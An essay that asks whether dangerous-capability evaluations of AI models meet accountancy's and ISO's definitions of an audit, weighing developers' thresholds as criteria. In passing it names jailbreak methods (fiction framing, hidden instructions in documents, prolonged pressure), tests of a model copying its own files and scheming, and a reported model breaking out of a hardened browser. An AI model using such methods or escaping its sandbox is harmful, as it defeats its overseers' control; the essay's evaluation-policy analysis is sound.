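# Do dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models count as audits?

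## What accountants mean by an audit and what AI evaluators do

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities, as do government institutes and some specialist organisations. The testers want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon, attack computer systems or escape its developer's control. This work is usually called dangerous-capability evaluation, or capability evaluation for short. It is also called auditing in the press, in policy papers and sometimes by the testers themselves.

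Loose use of the word "audit" matters when somebody has to act on the result. A hospital choosing a supplier, an insurer pricing a policy or an official who may object to a release needs to know what the evaluator who produced an "AI audit" undertook to do. In accountancy, the word has a settled meaning. An auditor checks a company's accounts against published criteria, follows the profession's binding standards, signs a conclusion and can be sued for reaching it carelessly. A reader who knows the word from accountancy may assume, perhaps wrongly, that an AI audit involves the same commitments.

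### The assurance engagement and its five elements

Accountants treat the audit of company accounts as one kind of assurance engagement. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for professional accountants worldwide, defines that term in ISAE 3000 (Revised), its general standard for subjects other than past financial results. The standard appears with an explanatory framework in the IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013). Under paragraph 12, a practitioner, the person or firm that does the checking, aims to gather "sufficient appropriate evidence" and express a conclusion designed to raise intended users' confidence in a piece of information. That information is the result of measuring something against criteria. The intended users are the people the practitioner expects to use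 the report, and they must include someone besides the responsible party, who answers for the thing being measured.

A company's managers apply a financial reporting framework to measure its financial position, its performance over the year and its cash flows, and they present the results in financial statements. The auditor's conclusion is about those statements, so an auditor can properly give a clean opinion on the statements of a failing company, provided they show the failure. Similarly, assurance that an AI developer has reported its test results correctly would not be assurance that the model is safe.

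The IAASB lists five elements, beginning with a relationship between three parties. In an audit of accounts, management is the responsible party, the audit firm is the practitioner and the shareholders are the intended users. The parties need not belong to three organisations. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), counts a board of directors and its managers as separate parties when the board wants assurance about operations the managers run. The intended users are harder to identify when a report goes on a public website. ICAEW's longer guide, *Structuring Assurance Engagements*, advises practitioners to accept such work only if they can identify a typical user, such as an investor, because otherwise they may be unable to tell which criteria are suitable.

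The next requirement is an appropriate subject matter, meaning one that people can identify and measure consistently against the criteria. The IAASB interprets this broadly, and its examples include the effectiveness of an IT system, a company's compliance with regulation and the capacity of a facility. The list does not include an AI model's ability to carry out a cyberattack, but it is only illustrative, and such an ability is fairly similar to a facility's capacity.

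Suitable criteria are the benchmarks used for the measurement. For accounts, they may be the International Financial Reporting Standards, and for a compliance report, they may be the relevant law or contract. Less formal benchmarks, such as a company's own code of conduct, can also be used if they are relevant and reliable, among other qualities, and available to the intended users. The choice of benchmark can change the result. In the IAASB's example, one person might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints a company resolved and another by the number of repeat purchases, and they could reach different conclusions about the same customers.

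The remaining elements are evidence and a written report. The board calls evidence "sufficient" when there is enough of it and "appropriate" when its quality is good enough. A financial auditor might ask the bank to confirm a balance, watch staff count the stock, recalculate the depreciation and compare this year's margins with last year's. The practitioner chooses the procedures, and must weigh evidence that contradicts the company's figures as well as evidence that supports them. The report must state a conclusion clearly. A practitioner who could not get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or, where the law allows it, withdraw.

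### Who measures, and with how much confidence

An audit of accounts is an attestation engagement. Someone other than the practitioner does the measuring, and the practitioner concludes whether the result is free from material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to affect what users decide. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring too. For example, a city council might hire a firm to measure how punctually a bus operator has run its services, without a report from the operator. The IAASB wrote the detailed requirements of ISAE 3000 for attestation engagements and lets practitioners adapt them to direct ones.

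Both arrangements have a counterpart in AI. An outside evaluator may go through test results that a developer has produced, which resembles attestation, or run its own tests, which resembles a direct engagement. The second resemblance is only partial, because the practitioner in a direct engagement must also gather evidence that the measurement is right. A firm that times the buses has to satisfy itself that its clocks were accurate and that it watched a fair selection of routes. An evaluator who runs a set of tasks and writes down the score still has to gather evidence that the score is right.

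Assurance also has two levels, which the IAASB defines by engagement risk, the risk that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion on information that is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and states an opinion in positive form, for example that the accounts comply with the reporting framework in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk and states only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. For historical financial information, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022), a national edition of an earlier version of the framework, calls the reasonable level an "audit" and the limited level a "review".

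For limited assurance, a practitioner may rely mostly on asking staff questions and comparing trends, examine fewer items, and use quarterly figures where a fuller engagement would use monthly ones. These examples come from the IAASB's notes to ISAE 3000, as reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the standard, *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2015).

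In the same notes the board breaks engagement risk into three parts. Inherent risk is the chance that an error arises in the first place, control risk the chance that the company's own checks let it through, and detection risk the chance that the practitioner then misses it. Auditing textbooks often multiply them:

engagement risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor puts the chance of a material error at 50 per cent and the chance that the company's checks miss it at 20 per cent. The chance that the accounts contain such an error when they reach the auditor is then 10 per cent. To hold engagement risk at 5 per cent, the auditor can miss at most half of such errors, or one in ten to hold it at 1 per cent. The board regards these risks as matters of judgement and does not expect anyone to measure them precisely, so the formula is mostly a guide to how much work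 the auditor should do, which increases as the company's own checks get weaker.

Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, since practitioners test samples and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Limited assurance ranges from a little more than inconsequential to just below reasonable, so the practitioner has to describe the work in some detail and tell readers that the assurance is substantially lower. According to the IAASB, a wrong conclusion can sometimes have such serious consequences for users that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful to them. Tests of whether a model could help build a weapon seem likely to be such a case. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, and a shortage of evidence is not an acceptable reason to switch from reasonable to limited assurance partway through.

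### Work that gives no assurance

Accountants also do careful checking that is not an audit. The kind that matters most for AI is the agreed-upon procedures engagement, which has its own standard, the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020). The practitioner and the client agree on a list of procedures, and the practitioner carries them out and reports the findings of each, without giving an opinion or conclusion. Suppose a charity claims its spending back from a funder, and the funder wants an accountant to look for a signed receipt for each of 60 invoices. The accountant reports that 57 had one and three did not, and the funder decides whether the missing receipts matter.

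The IAASB lists regulators, funding bodies and creditors among those who ask for such reports, and ICAEW suggests them as an option that may meet a client's need with less effort than assurance. But the practitioner's role is much narrower than in an assurance engagement, where the practitioner chooses the procedures and has to investigate further if something unexpected turns up. With agreed-upon procedures, the practitioner carries out only the listed procedures, and any change to the list requires a new agreement with the client. The IAASB says explicitly that this work is not an audit, a review or any other kind of assurance engagement.

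Consulting also falls outside the definition. A consultant applies technical skill to a client's problem, usually writes a long narrative report and generally works for that client's benefit alone. But according to the notes in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition, any service that meets the definition of an assurance engagement counts as one, even if the parties thought of it as consulting.

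ISAE 3000 applies to assurance engagements other than audits and reviews of historical financial information, for which the IAASB has separate standards. In this strict sense of "audit", nobody can audit an AI model, however good the work, just as nobody can audit a factory's greenhouse gas emissions. It would be pedantic to mark down every AI report on that ground, and the fair standard for AI work is the assurance engagement. People who are not accountants can also meet that standard, provided they comply with rules on ethics, independence and quality control at least as demanding as the profession's own. The IAASB also asks accountants whose reports give no assurance to avoid using "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately, since this could confuse readers. That advice is in the explanatory framework, which sets no requirements, and it does not bind AI evaluators outside the profession.

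Some people in the AI field have already proposed using ISAE 3000. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that the standard exists for subjects that do not fit financial auditing, and that AI systems are clearly among them. BABL AI sells AI audits and so stands to gain from this conclusion, but it reads the standard's scope correctly and concedes that the match is imperfect and needs more work.

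Accountants have given assurance on sustainability reports under ISAE 3000, a general standard. The IAASB has since written a dedicated standard, ISSA 5000, which takes over for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025). ISAE 3000 stays in use for other subjects outside historical financial information, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025). The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) includes some information gathering on other specific subjects, such as the tagging of digital company reports, but no project on AI systems. An accountant who takes on an AI model today can therefore follow the general procedure in ISAE 3000 but must look elsewhere for the criteria.

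### Testing, inspection and audit in the ISO standards

Engineers and manufacturers have their own vocabulary for assessment, which arguably fits AI evaluators better than that of accountancy. It comes from *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a standard published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The standard's central idea is the demonstration that something meets stated requirements, and several activities can contribute to this. Testing determines one or more characteristics of an object by following a procedure. Inspection examines the object to determine whether it conforms to detailed requirements, or to general ones if the inspector uses professional judgement. An audit gathers relevant information and evaluates it objectively to establish how far the object fulfils requirements fixed beforehand.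 Attestation means issuing a statement that the object has been shown to fulfil the requirements.

A bicycle helmet may make the differences easier to see.

| Activity | Bicycle helmet | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A laboratory drops the helmet on an anvil and records the force that reaches the head | An evaluator gives the model 40 hacking tasks and records how many it solves |
| Inspection | An inspector examines the strap, shell and label against detailed requirements | A reviewer examines the model's safeguards against a list of detailed requirements |
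| Audit | An auditor goes through the factory's records to see how far its quality system meets a standard | An auditor goes through the developer's records to see how far it followed its own safety framework |
| Attestation | A certification body issues a statement that the helmet meets the standard | An outside body issues a statement that the developer followed the framework |

The line between testing and auditing is not perfectly sharp, because a test report can include comments on whether the object meets the requirements. But a laboratory that has only tested helmets by dropping them on anvils has not carried out an audit.

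ISO uses "attestation" to mean the act of issuing a statement, while an accountant's attestation engagement is a whole piece of work in which someone other than the accountant did the measuring. The two vocabularies also differ on who can audit. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (ISO 19011, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic and independent process of obtaining objective evidence and judging it against criteria, and it allows an organisation to audit itself. Its introduction sorts audits by who performs them: internal audits are first-party, audits of a supplier by its customer are second-party, and audits for certification or for a regulator are third-party. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, an outside consultant who acts on a company's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work, and an outside evaluator who tests a model on the developer's terms may be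 too.

ISO's definition of "audit" is broader than the accountants' because it includes internal work and is not limited to financial statements. It is also weaker, because it sets no levels of assurance and a statement of conformity does not by itself give anyone a legal guarantee. Under both definitions, even good measurement is not enough on its own to count as an audit.

### How a capability evaluation runs

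A capability evaluation starts from a threat. The evaluators describe who might misuse the model, what harm that person wants to cause and which steps would be hard without help. For example, a small criminal group that wants to shut down a regional power company might have money and time, but nobody who can find weaknesses in an unfamiliar network and string several of them together. A model that could supply that skill would remove the group's main obstacle, so the evaluators concentrate on it and pay less attention to, say, whether the model can write a ransom note.

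Next, evaluators need tasks that stand in for the real thing, since they can't attack an actual power company as a test. For hacking, a common choice is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer and retrieves a hidden string of text. More elaborate versions simulate a whole office network. For biological weapons, evaluators may set written questions about why a laboratory procedure went wrong, or run a trial in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in task, some with the model's help and some without. To test for escape from control, they may check whether the model can copy its own files to another machine inside a sealed environment. How much any of these tasks reveals about the threat depends on how well the evaluators chose it.

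The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators try to get the model to perform as well as it can. Models often answer a bare question poorly when they could do far better with a command line, a web browser, detailed instructions and several hours to work. Evaluators write software that gives the model such tools, try different prompts, allow repeated attempts and sometimes train the model further on similar problems. They may also ask the developer for a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, since they learn little about a model's ability when it refuses. Elicitation can take more work than all the other steps together, and if evaluators do it badly, a capable model gets a low score.

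Scoring also involves choices. Models answer differently from one attempt to the next, so evaluators run each task many times. Suppose a model solves a task on 10 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. An evaluator could correctly report either figure. The higher one is more useful if an attacker can retry without anyone noticing, and the lower one if the attacker gets a single chance. Many evaluators also give the tasks to human experts, so that readers can judge whether a model's score is weak or alarming.

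In the last step, the developer compares the results with a capability threshold. Several developers have published safety frameworks, policies that name levels of ability that would call for stronger safeguards. A threshold is usually described in words, for example that the model could give substantial help to people with basic technical training who want to make a biological weapon. No single test score corresponds to such a description, so company staff consider the scores, the results of any trials with people and the opinions of specialists, and then judge whether the model has reached the threshold. If the model fails at tasks much easier than the threat would require, they can sometimes conclude from that alone that it is still some way below the threshold. The developer commonly publishes a summary in a system card, a document released with the model, and outside evaluators may publish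 their own reports.

In ISO's terms, an evaluation is testing up to and including the score. Only the comparison with a threshold could make it more than testing, because that is the only step where someone checks the results against a requirement.

### Red-teaming and bias tests

Red-teaming takes its name from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. The testers attack the model in whatever way seems promising. They may present a forbidden request as fiction, switch languages, hide instructions in a document that the model will read, or press it over a long conversation until it stops refusing. There is normally no fixed list of tasks and no pass mark, and a good red-teamer drops the plan as soon as something interesting turns up. The testers produce a collection of failures that the developer can try to fix. They often care more about whether the model's safeguards hold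 than about the limits of its ability, though one team may do both kinds of work. A short list of failures can mean that the model is robust or that the testers were tired, unimaginative or short of time.

A bias test measures whether a system's outcomes differ between groups of people. The standard case is hiring software. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the software passes 80 of the men and 45 of the women on to an interview. The selection rates are 40 per cent and 30 per cent. The women's impact ratio, which is their selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. A test of this sort is called a "bias audit" in a New York City law. It is far easier to repeat than a capability evaluation, and anyone with the same data will get 0.75, but the calculation doesn't show whether 0.75 is acceptable.

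### Four checks for the holder of a report

A reader can now check an AI report in three steps. The first is to identify the parties and the criteria: who did the work, who is responsible for the system, who besides the developer may rely on the result, and what benchmark, if any, the evaluators used. The second is to judge whether there was enough evidence, of good enough quality, to support the claim. The third is to see whether the author commits to a conclusion, with what degree of confidence, and under which professional standards.

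The last check is liability, meaning who pays if the report is wrong and somebody relied on it. Liability is not one of the five elements. According to the IAASB, whether a practitioner owes users a legal duty depends on the circumstances of each case and the law of the country concerned. Liability still belongs among the checks, since people trust an auditor's signature partly because they understand that a careless auditor may have to pay damages.

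## Checking the parties, the claim and the criteria

An AI evaluation report usually names a developer and an evaluator, but the roles can be more complicated than those of a company and its auditor. The IAASB has a separate term, the engaging party, for whoever hires the practitioner, and it treats whoever does the measuring as a further role. Its notes to ISAE 3000, as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants reproduces them, allow one organisation to fill several of these roles. A developer could be responsible for a model, measure its abilities and hire an outsider to check the measurements, and still meet the standard. But the outsider would have to be independent and expect somebody besides the developer to use the report.

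### Who commissions, pays, grants access and publishes

In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot scheme in which four outside organisations work inside the company. They are METR, which measures how much AI models can do on their own; Apollo Research, best known for its tests of scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people who oversee it; Transluce; and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will evaluate the alignment of its models (roughly, whether the models behave as intended), its safeguards and its monitoring systems. OpenAI is responsible for the models and also set up the scheme. Its protocols cover the scope of the work, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication.

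An accountant would put many of these matters in an engagement letter, the written agreement with the client. But the pilot isn't mainly about dangerous capabilities, so a reader of a METR or Apollo report on a model's hacking ability can't assume the same terms applied.

Outside the pilot, too, developers largely decide who tests their unreleased models, and when. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, companies bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* provides for outside parties "where required or appropriate". In August 2026, OpenAI thought that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026),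 it promised to work with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" to test the model.

Shareholders often vote on who audits their company, but the users of AI reports rarely have a similar say. Anthropic has moved slightly in that direction. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, has had the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to the change log for the company's safety policy (Anthropic, 2026).

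Government evaluators don't need a developer to hire them. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Department of Commerce. Either can decide for itself what to study, but it generally needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. CAISI didn't need that cooperation to evaluate DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and an evaluator can download and run them without asking the company. In such a case the government is both engaging party and practitioner, and the company is the responsible party even though it hasn't hired the evaluator. ISAE 3000 allows this arrangement. The practitioner should normally get the responsible party to acknowledge its responsibility in writing, but can sometimes rely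 on other evidence, and should consider whether the company will have a chance to comment.

A fee from the developer does not disqualify an evaluator, since companies pay their own auditors. Dependence on the developer is a bigger worry. When Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood, posted notes on third-party risk assessment on the forum LessWrong, one commenter compared evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that, in the commenter's telling, kept quiet about Enron's accounts because Enron was too big a client to lose. Buck agreed that the tension was worrying, but replied that Redwood depended little on official relationships with developers and could survive without them. An evaluator that mostly tests unreleased models might not survive without such relationships, even if it never charged a fee. A good report would therefore disclose free access to models and computing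 power as well as any payments. The Frontier Model Forum lists sustainable funding for assessors among the field's unsolved problems.

To protect trade secrets, the forum advises giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. By contrast, the notes in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition suggest that the practitioner ask the company to agree to hand over all the relevant information it knows of, supply more on request and allow unrestricted access to staff. A practitioner who expects the client's restrictions to make it impossible to reach a conclusion must normally refuse to take the job on as assurance. An AI evaluator with narrow access may still do useful work, but the report should list what the evaluator asked for and did not get.

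The right to publish matters just as much. Suppose a developer commissions four evaluations and can block publication of any of them. If only one report appears and it is reassuring, readers can't tell whether the other three were too. Some delay is reasonable, for example to let a software company fix a flaw before criminals read about it. But the parties should agree whether the developer can block publication or only delay it before anyone sees the results.

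A reader also needs to know whom the evaluator expected to rely on the report. The Frontier Model Forum uses "supplementation" for outside work in which specialists design tests for a developer's internal use because the developer lacks the expertise or the staff. If only the developer uses the results, there is no third party, so the work can't be assurance and is closer to consulting. The developer may still mention the specialists in public, and readers may take this as an endorsement. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner deciding whether a job has a rational purpose should consider whether the client wants to attach the practitioner's name to the subject inappropriately.

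### Producing facts and reviewing evidence

Two evaluators of the same model can vouch for different things. One may vouch for a score, such as 18 of 40 hacking tasks solved, while the other vouches that the developer had good grounds to place the model below a capability threshold. Buck calls producing scores and similar findings "fact generation" and assessing arguments "evidence analysis". The two seem to need different skills, and Buck finds it strange that widely cited papers on AI auditing so often conflate them. Buck also suspects that in the most dangerous period outsiders should produce only a small share of the relevant facts, with companies reporting the rest.

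Fact generation corresponds roughly to a direct engagement, and evidence analysis to attestation. The table applies this comparison to several projects that Buck classifies. Its third column shows whether the conclusion relies on facts missing from the report, and whose facts they are.

| Work | The outsider's part | Undisclosed facts behind the conclusion | Nearest kind of assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
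| Capability evaluations by METR and the UK AI Security Institute | Produces facts | The evaluator's | Direct engagement |
| Apollo Research's tests for scheming | Produces facts | None | Direct engagement |
| CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek | Produces facts | None | Direct engagement |
| METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk | Reviews evidence | The developer's | Attestation engagement |
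| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Does both | A few of the developers' | Some of each |

The matches in the last column are loose. An evaluator who only publishes a score has given no conclusion. A reviewer who reads the developer's documents and comments on the reasoning also falls short, because a practitioner in an attestation engagement has to gather evidence. For example, an auditor who asks the bank to confirm a balance produces a fact to check someone else's figure. Buck's division of labour may well suit AI evaluators, but an assurance practitioner can't fully follow it.

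Some reviews come closer to attestation than others. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, uses the word "confirmation" for outside work that checks a developer's assessment, and lists three ways to do it. Assessors can rerun the developer's tests, usually those with surprising or safety-critical results or scores close to a threshold. They can examine whether the tests measure the right thing, such as whether questions about dangerous microbes test the ability to make weapons or only general knowledge of microbiology. Or they can follow the developer's reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. The forum concedes that a reviewer who only follows the reasoning learns how the developer meant its safeguards to work, but much less about how they work in practice. It also says that its guidance does not cover broader AI auditing, so it doesn't treat confirmation and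 auditing as the same activity.

An audit can rely on evidence that is never published. Auditors see payroll records and contracts that shareholders do not, and part of their job is to turn that evidence into a conclusion outsiders can use. METR and the UK AI Security Institute have good reasons to keep some test tasks private, since publication could help attackers or let the answers leak into the training data of future models. Under ISAE 3000, however, evidence may stay confidential but the criteria must be available to the intended users. If an evaluator writes that a model "passed" a private set of tasks and gives no pass mark, users cannot tell what "passed" means.

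Most capability evaluations make claims about what a model can do now. Buck contrasts this with whether a developer is on track to handle later risks, which is what SaferAI, another outside assessor, rates. A developer can do well on one and badly on the other, so a test of its current model won't show whether it will be ready for its next one. Assessing future preparedness also requires much more contentious assumptions.

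### Three developers' thresholds

An evaluator needs criteria to judge whether a score is dangerously high, and the most likely candidates at present are the developer's own capability thresholds. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that the field had no technical standards for dangerous-capability evaluations, which made results hard to compare.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 on 8 July, is the most recent framework from the three large developers considered here. One of its thresholds covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background.

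OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown software flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. It was still applying these thresholds in September.

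Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) critical capability levels. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) describes it as covering models that could alter people's beliefs and behaviour "at scale in high-stakes contexts". An evaluator would have to work from the exact wording in force, not a journalist's summary of the earlier version. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, introduced tracked capability levels. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, these call for a proportionate response when a risk becomes significant but before the model reaches a critical level.

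### Would two evaluators reach the same verdict?

The IAASB requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The practitioner has to consider all five qualities, but uses professional judgement to decide how much each one matters in a particular job.

Criteria are relevant if they produce information that helps the intended users make decisions. The thresholds are relevant, at least for users who care about severe harm. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and at the Critical level it requires them during development as well, so a verdict has immediate consequences. An official deciding whether to object to a release could also use the verdict. A hospital choosing software to summarise patients' notes would learn very little from it and would need different criteria.

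Criteria are complete if they include everything that could reasonably be expected to change the users' decisions. In its threshold for known weapons, Anthropic specifies little about how much time and money the would-be attackers have or what they could achieve without the model. It is much more specific in its threshold for new kinds of weapons, which describes a team with millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from leading programmes, and takes as the baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI also sets a baseline in its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, under which a model must give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. An evaluator who let the comparison group use a 2026 search engine, with AI answers at the top of the page, would probably find less assistance and would not be using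 OpenAI's baseline.

The thresholds are weakest on reliability. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners in similar circumstances would measure the same thing reasonably consistently. ICAEW suggests testing laws and regulations by asking whether two materially different accounts of the same subject could both count as properly prepared. If so, the text is probably too vague to use as criteria on its own. The same test works for a safety framework.

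Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" seems to fail it. One biosecurity specialist might call a model's help significant if it saved a novice a month of library research, while another might do so only if it let the novice complete a step that would otherwise have been impossible. Anthropic writes in the policy that it can't yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and that parties may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. When Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, it said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

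OpenAI's wording looks firmer, and the company has used it on a real case. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. By 1 September it had decided that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and that it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control of it. Astra also discovered two unknown flaws during a test built on 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

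OpenAI's decision was cautious and may well have been right, but a competent evaluator could accept all of these results and still disagree with it. They could object that a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems, or ask where the evidence on "all severity levels" was. OpenAI also loosened the wording when it announced the verdict. It said Astra could do these things without a person guiding each step, whereas the threshold requires the model to do them without human intervention. If an engineer restarted a stuck attempt twice in a week, the model might meet the looser version and fail the stricter one.

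People applying Google DeepMind's manipulation level would probably disagree first about what "at scale" and "high-stakes" mean. A model that shifts the voting intentions of 3 per cent of the people who talk to it could count as a serious danger or as no worse than an ordinary advertising campaign. Google DeepMind (2025) says it sharpened the definitions of its critical levels in version 3.0, and an evaluator would have to check whether such questions can be settled from the current text. The tracked levels also require a judgement about which risks have become significant.

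Neutral criteria are free from bias. A developer has an interest in thresholds that its models don't reach, because crossing one means expense and delay. That alone doesn't show that the wording is biased, and the Astra verdict came after OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release. The developer's ability to change the criteria is a greater concern. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It has published its reasons, and some of the changes made the policy clearer, but an evaluator should still name the version used and confirm that it was in force when the tests began.

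Criteria are understandable if the intended users can follow them. ICAEW adds that the resulting conclusions should not be open to significantly different interpretations. One of Anthropic's thresholds had this fault. In version 3.0 of the policy, it referred to AI that would compress two years of progress into one. According to Anthropic, readers could have taken this to mean either that AI abilities as a whole would improve twice as fast or that researchers would be twice as productive. Version 3.1 clarified that the threshold referred to the overall improvement in AI abilities.

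The current text gives a numerical example. If better algorithms and more computing power normally improve AI ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress means two years' improvement in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). Two evaluators are far more likely to agree about that than about "significantly help", although they must still judge whether AI plausibly caused much of the acceleration.

The thresholds therefore seem relevant to the right users and fairly easy to follow in outline, but most are not yet reliable enough to support an assurance conclusion on their own. The IAASB says vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria, and a phrase like "significantly help" is hard to distinguish from a vague description.

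### Criteria that developers write for themselves

Assurance standards do not forbid criteria written by the company under examination, though some people would reject these thresholds because the company wrote them and could choose ones it was unlikely to fail. According to the notes in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition, criteria can come from a law, a recognised body of experts, a journal article or a commercial product, or someone can design them for one particular engagement. ICAEW gives many examples of engagements that use criteria developed inside the company, on subjects from bribery prevention to risk management.

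A practitioner can normally presume that criteria from a law or a recognised expert body are suitable if they are relevant to users, but must examine purpose-built criteria more carefully. Purpose-built criteria are unsuitable if they would lead to a misleading report. The IAASB would like the users or the engaging party to acknowledge that such criteria suit the users' purposes, and thinks an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the users helped to choose them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish their frameworks, so the thresholds are available to users, as the IAASB requires. The internal rules staff use to turn test results into a verdict are much harder for outsiders to see.

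Governments have partly accepted the developers' role. Under SB 53, a 2025 California law, companies design their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this a combination of flexibility and independent accountability in *Trust but Verify*. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate document how its practices fit the California law and the European Union's code of practice, and says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. But official acceptance of a framework doesn't make its thresholds precise enough for an assurance conclusion.

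When a law is too general to use as criteria on its own, the accountancy body ICAEW advises the company's managers to write a "basis of preparation", a document that explains how they have applied the law to their company and why. The practitioner then uses the law and the document together. ICAEW says a company must turn even ISO/IEC 27001, a well-known information security standard, into specific objectives before anyone can give assurance against it. An AI developer could do the same with its thresholds by keeping the phrase "significantly help" in its policy and publishing a document that names the task, the people who will attempt it, the tools they may use and the result that would count as significant.

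Such a document would cover only part of the threat, which is allowed. If suitable criteria exist for one aspect of a subject, the practitioner can give assurance on that aspect, but may need to tell readers that the conclusion does not extend to the rest. For example, an evaluator might conclude that a model gives novices little help with one laboratory procedure, and state that this conclusion does not cover whether the model could help them build a weapon.

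### An example: how much help is significant?

Suppose a developer recruits 200 novices and asks each to make one attempt at a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a weapon. It randomly assigns 100 of them to work with the model and 100 to work without it. In the group with the model 32 succeed, compared with 20 in the other group. The uplift, meaning the improvement the model brings, is 12 percentage points.

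If the criterion is that the model must not provide "significant uplift", competent experts could agree on these figures and still disagree about whether the model meets it. A biosecurity specialist could call the uplift significant because the success rate rose by more than half, from 20 to 32 per cent. A statistician, using the word in its technical sense, could say that the result just misses the usual 5 per cent level, so chance remains a possible explanation. A third expert could say that a rise of 12 percentage points on one step hardly matters when a weapon requires dozens of steps.

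Now suppose the criterion is that the model must raise the success rate by no more than 10 percentage points. That question has an answer, though this trial is too small to give it. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance might move it, is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.32 × 0.68 / 100) ≈ 0.061

or 6.1 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way from 12, so it runs from about 0 to 24 points. The true uplift could easily be 5 points, which would meet the criterion, or 20, which would not. Other results would have settled the matter.

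| Novices in each group | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift in points | 95% interval in points | No more than 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 32% | 12 | 0 to 24 | Undecided |
| 100 | 20% | 55% | 35 | 22 to 48 | No |
| 1,000 | 20% | 25% | 5 | 1 to 9 | Yes |

A bigger trial would help, but if the success rates stayed at 20 and 32 per cent, the developer would need about 3,600 novices in each group for the whole interval to lie above 10 points. Deciding a case close to the threshold takes many participants, and a developer that chooses a threshold should consider this before it starts recruiting.

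The criterion also needs a rule for results whose interval crosses the 10-point limit, as it does for the model in the first row. That model has not passed if passing requires the whole interval to lie at or below 10 points, but it has not failed if failing requires the whole interval to lie above 10. Unless the criterion specifies which rule applies, two evaluators with the same data and the same limit could give the developer opposite answers. For a task connected with weapons, the first rule, which is stricter, seems better because the developer can run a larger trial if it thinks the model deserves to pass.

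## Checking whether the evidence is enough

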